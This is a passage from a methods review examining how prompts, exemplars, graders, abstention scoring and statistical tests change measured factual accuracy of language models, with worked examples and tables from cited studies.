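Verification halved the number of unsupported facts and removed few supported ones. In the version in the table, the model answers each checking question in a separate prompt and then compares the answers with the draft. Without the explicit comparison, the score was 63.7. When the model wrote and answered the questions in a single prompt that included the draft, the score was lower, at 60.8, probably because the model tended to repeat its own errors.

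The form of the checking question also mattered. In another list task, precision (the share of listed items that are correct) was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. The researchers noticed that a model tends to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not it is true. As with "Are you sure?", the model does better when the question doesn't suggest an answer.

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning left the biography score unchanged and lowered the chat model's scores on all three other tasks. On the lists of people born in a given city, it raised the average number of correct names from 0.55 to 0.75 but also raised the average number of wrong names from 3.93 to 8.92. A program extracted the names from the chat model's responses, so it may have counted names that appeared only in the reasoning.

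Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that neither instruction tuning nor chain-of-thought prompting reduces hallucination. The evidence on tuning is weak, because the two Llama models have different base models and only one received exemplars. On MultiSpanQA, a set of closed-book questions with several answers, the chat model gave about as many correct answers as the few-shot base model (recall of 0.40 against 0.38), but it scored far lower overall because its precision was 0.13 against 0.40. Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that tuned models add extraneous content. Exemplars from the task, which the chat model lacked, would have shown it what to leave out.

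The comparison between verification and plain few-shot prompting is more reliable, because it uses one base model. But without outside data, verification can only check claims against what the model learned in training. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that it may then confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering.

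### Length and the number of claims

FActScore penalises false claims but not omissions, so a model can raise its score by saying less. Suppose a biography has $n$ claims, of which a share $p$ is supported, and the model adds $m$ claims of which a share $r$ is supported. The new score is

$$p' = \frac{np + mr}{n + m},$$

which is lower than $p$ whenever $r$ is lower than $p$. With ten claims at 80% and ten more at 50%, the score falls to 65%, although the reader has five more true facts. If a model begins with the facts it knows best, any prompt that lengthens its answers will tend to lower the score.

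Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that the three sample biographies in their few-shot prompt largely determined how much the base model wrote. To test whether length explained the chat model's low score, they cut its biographies to ten sentences. The score rose only from 41.3 to 42.7, so length alone does not account for the 14.6-point gap between the two models. This control is imperfect because a model prompted for a short biography may include safer facts than those in the first ten sentences of a long one.

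A measure that also rewards coverage can reverse the ranking. Let $P$ be the share of claims that are supported, $S$ the number of supported claims and $K$ the number of facts a reader wants. A combined score is

$$F_K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right).$$

Based on the averages in the table, when a reader wants ten facts, the zero-shot chat model scores about 58% and the few-shot base model scores about 70%, or 79% with verification. When the reader wants 25 facts, the chat model still scores 58%, but the few-shot base model falls to 45%, or 47% with verification.

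These results come from models from 2023, and short answers are a poor guide to how newer models behave in long answers. Gong and colleagues found that exemplars clearly improved short answers in some models but barely changed the factuality of biographies. Ma and Hewitt, and Wang and colleagues, measured the gains from thinking mode on short questions, where each answer contains one fact and length hardly matters. In a biography, thinking mode could help a model check a claim before writing it, as the verification steps do, but it could also lead the model to include more claims. To distinguish these effects, researchers would need to count supported and unsupported claims separately, with thinking on and off.

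## How grading and reporting choices change published scores

The choice of grader can change a measured improvement as much as the prompt can. Ma and Hewitt used two graders on GPT-OSS-20B before and after training it on TriviaQA by reinforcement learning. The model gained 27.1 points by exact match but 9.9 points by their looser grader, which extracts the answer first. The table gives both sets of scores in percent. It also covers HotpotQA, whose questions combine two or more facts, and a version of the model fine-tuned on those of its own reasoning texts that had led to correct answers.

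| Test | Grader | Original model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | exact match | 36.5 | 38.8 | 63.6 |
| | extracted answer | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | exact match | 6.0 | 6.1 | 18.2 |
| | extracted answer | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | exact match | 7.5 | 7.3 | 17.0 |
| | extracted answer | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | exact match | 1.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
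| | extracted answer | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

The difference between the two graders' scores is roughly the share of questions that the model answered correctly but in the wrong form. On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning reduced that share from 23.6% to 6.4%, which accounts for 17.2 of the 27.1 points. The reward encouraged this by giving one point for an exact match and half a point for an answer that only contained the reference, and by deducting 0.1 points if the model left out the tags that mark an answer.

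The grader also affects the measured gap between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning scores 24.8 points higher under exact match and 6.2 points higher with extracted answers. On SimpleQA, it leads by 1.4 points under exact match and 0.1 with extracted answers.

Even the 9.9 points may not all come from better recall. Wrong answers and abstentions both received zero reward, so training did not favor abstaining over guessing. Neither score shows how many abstentions the model replaced with guesses.

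### Rules, judges and the wording of answers

Rule-based grading can make a model look more sensitive to its prompt than it is. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven instruction-tuned models with 12 prompt templates and graded them both by rules and with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, as the judge. On the science test ARC-Challenge, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under the rules, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points under the rules and 0.5 points under the judge. (The paper gives a range of 17 points under the judge, but 12 scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3 points, so the range was probably 1.7.)

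The judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the rules accept equivalent expressions, the correlation was 0.96 with both methods, so rules can work well if they allow for different ways of writing an answer.

However, the comparison on ARC-Challenge changed both the grader and the kind of answer being graded. Under the rules, the model's answer was the option to which it gave the highest probability, while the judge marked an answer that the model had written. For SimpleQA, Hua and colleagues used only the judge, and scores varied little between templates. When people checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions, they reached the same verdict under all 12 templates for 88% of the questions, presumably including some that the model always got wrong.

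Another weakness of scoring options by probability is that the result depends on the test author's exact wording. For *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on the same documents, one in English and one in Spanish translation. On ARC-Easy, the easier version of the science test, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3%. Dividing each option's log-probability by its number of tokens widened the gap from 5.3 to 8.0 points. When the models wrote their own answers and were graded by exact match, the gap nearly disappeared, with scores of 33.1% and 33.2%.

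Translation errors could explain part of the gap, but a model trained on English text that had been translated into Spanish and back also scored differently from the ordinary English model. To correct for the gap, the researchers scored each option by its most probable paraphrase. For written answers, they added more phrasings to the list of reference answers, which removed the gap on Natural Questions and narrowed it on TriviaQA.

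Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points in the smallest English model, while doing the same for only the wrong options lowered it by about 12 points. Picking the most probable of several wordings for one option favours that option even if the model would otherwise be guessing. The 8-point gain is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Janeiro and colleagues' conclusion that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing.

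Different judges usually agree when grading short factual answers. Calderon and colleagues had GPT-5 regrade 4,160 responses that Gemini 2.5 Pro had marked, and the two agreed on 98.2% of them. One disagreement was over the answer "approximately 160 million" for the number of iPhone 11s sold, when the reference answer was 159.2 million. Disagreement on 1.8% of responses hardly matters for a gain of 15 points, but it could matter for a gain of one or two.

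### An abstention example

How abstentions are scored can reverse the ranking of two prompts. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a plain prompt, then gets the same questions with a prompt that tells it to decline when unsure.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Accuracy among attempted answers | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40 |
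| Decline when unsure | 36 | 24 | 40 | 36% | 60% | 45 |

The second prompt scores worse on accuracy and better on the other two measures. It gives the user four fewer right answers and 36 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $t$ points, the totals are $40 - 60t$ and $36 - 24t$, so the second prompt is better whenever $t$ is greater than 1/9. A user would prefer the first prompt only if they considered wrong answers almost harmless.

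Calderon and colleagues leave unattempted and partly correct answers out of a question's grade, so a question with one right answer and seven abstentions gets full marks. This made little difference in their study because such responses were rare. The share of facts that GPT-5 knew with or without thinking stayed between 84.1% and 85.3% under three ways of handling these responses. The same rule would matter far more for Claude Opus 4, which declined almost two thirds of the questions on SimpleQA Verified.

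### What published scores leave out

Readers can allow for these choices only if the publisher states them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) surveyed ten benchmarks and found that none measured how much of the variation in scores came from the prompt or the sampling temperature. Two of them, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, give margins of error, but these cover only the choice of questions.

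Evaluations that use the same software can still have different setups. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, ran on lm-evaluation-harness. Two research teams at Meta used this program in 2026 with quite different settings. Janeiro and colleagues put five examples in the prompt and mostly scored the answer options by the probability the model gave them. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used no examples in its main results and asked models to write the letter of their chosen option.

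The reasoning setting also varies. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and note that many evaluators do the same to save computation, while Calderon and colleagues ran it both with reasoning off and at its default setting. Prompt labels can also be misleading. The default TruthfulQA prompt contains six exemplars, although its creators call it zero-shot.

Ma and Hewitt measured scores of 36.5%, 45.2% and 60.1% for the original GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA, depending on the grader and on whether reasoning was on. Without those details, a reader who saw 36.5% in one table and 60.1% in another might easily think the scores belonged to two different models.

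### Whether exemplars hurt DeepSeek-R1

Developers sometimes recommend a prompt setting for their own model. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that few-shot examples consistently lowered the performance of its reasoning model R1, and advised users to ask their questions without them. Other tests of R1 and related models have given mixed results.

*Absurd World* (2026) supports DeepSeek's advice. On reasoning problems under seven sets of rules, an updated version of R1 scored 100% without exemplars and between 88% and 98% with them. On physics problems in *Symbolic or Numerical?* (2025), R1's mistakes in identifying assumptions fell from six to three with exemplars, while its mistakes in breaking down a problem rose from seven to eight. These counts are too small to show an effect in either direction.

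*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports large gains from exemplars in smaller models trained on R1's outputs. On AIME24, a set of 2024 competition problems, a single exemplar with reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 467% relative to a direct prompt. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the direct prompt must have scored below 18%. Such a low score suggests that the direct prompt kept the model from reasoning properly. If so, the gain is weak evidence about the effect of exemplars. Adding more exemplars seldom helped and often lowered the score.

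None of these tests measures factual recall, so they can't show whether DeepSeek's advice applies to closed-book questions. The closest evidence comes from Casademunt and colleagues' work on censored subjects, where few-shot examples helped the updated R1, probably by making it less likely to refuse.

### A conflict over rephrased questions

Two studies of factual questions got different results on whether phrasing matters. Calderon and colleagues compared questions worded closely after Wikipedia with more conversational versions. They ran 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models with and without thinking on four pairs of question types, and found no significant effect. Gong and colleagues had a GPT-4 model rephrase 2,000 EntityQuestions items with minor, moderate and radical changes. The accuracy of their fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B models fell at all three levels of change.

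Narrow fine-tuning is the most obvious explanation. Gong and colleagues trained their models for up to 20 passes over thousands of questions built from a few fixed templates, such as "Who is Caitlin Thomas married to?" The original test questions used the same templates, but the rephrased ones did not. Calderon and colleagues tested general-purpose models, whose training covers many ways of asking a question. Jang, Kim and Lee's experiments with invented countries support this explanation, because models trained on only one form of request often failed on others.

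The grading may also have contributed. Gong and colleagues used exact match, so a full sentence in reply to a rephrased question would be marked wrong even if it named the right person. The "radical" rephrasings may have changed the meaning of the questions too. Calderon and colleagues used search results to filter out ambiguous questions, and dropped a fact if any version of its question failed.

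The tests by Calderon and colleagues could also have missed some effects. Because 104 tests would produce about five false alarms at the usual 5% level, they applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. This method orders the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m\sum_{i=1}^{m} 1/i}.$$

The correction then treats the $k$ smallest p-values as significant. With $m = 104$ and $q = 0.05$, an effect that appears in only one test is significant only if its p-value is below about 0.00009. For two separate samples of 2,150 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the difference would have to be about 6 points. A test that compared the two versions of each question could detect a smaller difference. The correction could also detect a smaller difference if many models showed the same effect, and about 4 points would have been enough if it appeared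 in all 104 tests. The result is therefore evidence against a large general effect, but not against an effect of a few points in a particular model.

The tests also compare overall success rates, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right under both wordings, another 10 only under the first, and another 10 only under the second. It scores 60% both times, although the wording determines whether it gets 20 of the questions right.

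Narrow fine-tuning and strict grading are probably enough to explain the conflict. One could test this directly by giving the rephrased questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as Meta released it and grading the answers both by exact match and with a judge.

### Testing with several prompts

A growing number of studies measure prompt sensitivity by running each test many times with small changes to the prompt. Romanou and colleagues changed the prompts of six multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA and MMLU, in ways that should not affect the correct answers. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in points, for the most harmful change of each kind. Padding means stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, and added context includes personas and emotional phrases.

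| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to any model's score except GPT-5's. This is fairly consistent with the findings of Calderon and colleagues. Typos lowered every model's score by at least 6 points. These are the worst results in each group, so a typical change would lower scores less. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer.

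A single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases, though presumably two nearly equal models swapping places is enough to count. Romanou and colleagues also find that, in some models, up to half of the total variation comes from differences across prompts within the same question, rather than differences between questions. In the example above with 60% accuracy under both wordings, this share would be 21%, even though the score did not change. Each model answered each version only once, so some of this variation may be random.

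Other studies find that the effect depends on the kind of rewording and on the test. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) tested 23 models without exemplars. Replacing words with synonyms changed Mistral-Large's MMLU score by 9.4 points, while restructuring sentences changed it by 2.0 points. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish tests, includes five prompts for each task and question format. Scores were similar across prompts on many tasks, but on one reading test the average over all models ranged from about 37% to 57%.

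Using several prompts costs more, so a researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between more prompts and more questions. Messing treats this as a problem of reducing variance. In simplified form, the variance of a score averaged over $N$ questions and $V$ prompts is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_{qp}^2}{NV},$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance between questions, $\sigma_p^2$ the variance between prompts, and $\sigma_{qp}^2$ the variance from prompts that suit some questions better than others. More questions reduce the first and third terms but not the second.

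On MMLU, Messing found that accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 points. With 200 questions, the error from sampling questions is about 2.6 points, so the choice of prompt hardly matters. With 10,000 questions, the sampling error is below 0.4 points, and the choice of prompt becomes the larger source of error. Once Messing had used all the available questions, adding prompts reduced the error to about half that of a single prompt.

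Messing warns against treating direct and chain-of-thought prompts as two wordings of the same prompt. Switching between them can change how the software reads the answer, or even what the test measures. A researcher should average over wordings within each condition and report the two conditions separately.

### Differences that exemplars can hide

Few-shot testing can make two differently trained models look alike. Gong and colleagues note that researchers often use few-shot prompts to judge methods for selecting training data. In their experiments, instruct Llama scored more than 10 points higher when trained on known facts than on unknown ones, but the gap almost disappeared when the prompt included examples with reasoning. A few-shot comparison would therefore have suggested that the choice of training data made no difference.

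Whether that conclusion would be wrong depends on how people will use the model. If every request will come with well-chosen exemplars, the few-shot result is the relevant one. But most people who ask a chat model factual questions supply no exemplars, and for them the gap of 10 points matters. Testing without exemplars can instead understate what a model knows if it needs help retrieving facts. Researchers who report both settings don't have to guess which one applies.

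### Older truthfulness methods on newer models

A method's reputation can also depend on which models researchers first tested it on. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, retested methods that change how a model produces its answer without changing its parameters. In earlier tests, DoLA, which compares the outputs of early and late layers, had raised the TruthfulQA score of the base model LLaMA-7B by 12 points, and inference-time intervention had raised Alpaca's by 32.6 points.

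Llama-3-8B-Instruct already scores 61.1% on the test, counting only answers that are both true and informative. In a trial on 100 questions, it scored 59% with ordinary decoding, 58% with the best version of DoLA and 56% with the best version of inference-time intervention. Sun had to rewrite DoLA because the original code does not run on Llama 3, so the rewrite could account for part of the difference.

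Sun also trained an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the model's word probabilities. It appeared to add 7.5 points when the training data overlapped with the test and a single judge graded the answers. With separate training data and all 817 questions, the score fell by 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. Sun attributes most of the original gain to the overlap, but the score fell by 1.5 points in another run with the same 27% overlap, so the cause is less certain than Sun suggests.

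The choice of judge made an even larger difference. The table gives the percentage of answers marked both true and informative for the same 100 questions.

| Judge | Ordinary decoding | With the adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, default instructions | 59 | 60 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, detailed marking scheme | 83 | 80 | −3 |
| Qwen-235B | 70 | 49 | −21 |

This disagreement is much wider than the one between graders of short answers. TruthfulQA answers are often longer and more qualified, which leaves more to the judge's interpretation.

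Some of the methods mostly made the model more cautious. Contrastive decoding subtracts the preferences of a weaker model. Strengthening this subtraction raised the share of true answers from 84% to 93%, but informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, and answers that were both true and informative fell from 66% to 40%. In another variant, Sun asked the model only to verify its answer. The score dropped to 8% because the model usually replied yes or no, not because it had lost knowledge.

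Chain-of-thought prompting did better, raising Llama's scores by 12.0 points on TruthfulQA, 19.4 on HaluEval and 5.6 on TriviaQA. Qwen2.5-7B gained 29.5 points on HaluEval and 16.0 on TriviaQA but lost 0.6 on TruthfulQA. An instruction to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences raised Llama's TruthfulQA score by 14 points while halving the length of its answers, so longer answers do not explain the 12.0-point gain.

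These gains also deserve some caution. Llama's 12-point gain on TruthfulQA was measured on only 200 questions, and another of Sun's results shrank when the sample grew. Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer added 12 points on 100 questions but only 3.1 on all 817. Sun also estimates that even all 817 questions would often be too few to detect an effect smaller than 4.8 points, so the older methods may still provide small benefits that the study missed.

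### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

The most informative comparison gives the same model the same questions under both prompts and records what happens to each answer. Suppose that with 1,000 questions, adding reasoning turns 117 wrong answers into right ones and 75 right answers into wrong ones. These are close to the rates for Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA. McNemar's test, which Ma and Hewitt also used, ignores the answers that stayed the same. With $b$ answers gained and $c$ lost, the statistic is

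$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Here the statistic is $42^2/192$, or about 9.2. If the two prompts were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the test had 200 questions, with 23 gained and 15 lost, the net gain would be almost the same (4.0 points instead of 4.2), but the statistic would be only about 1.7, which is not significant. At these rates, a researcher would need about 850 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

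Pairing the results makes the test more sensitive. If accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% between two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the corresponding statistic would be about 3.6, just short of significance. Readers cannot run the paired test if a paper publishes only the two percentages.

McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of prompt. A researcher who wants to know whether exemplars help in general should therefore choose several sets of exemplars and several wordings in advance, and report the results for all of them. Running the same prompt twice would show how many answers change because of the model's random sampling alone. When a test has only a few possible answers, a trivial baseline, such as always giving the most common one, is also useful.

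Abstentions need their own counts because the test treats them as wrong answers. If 50 of the 75 lost answers had become abstentions and 25 had become false statements, the statistic would still be 9.2, but users would see 50 fewer false answers than if all 75 had become false statements.
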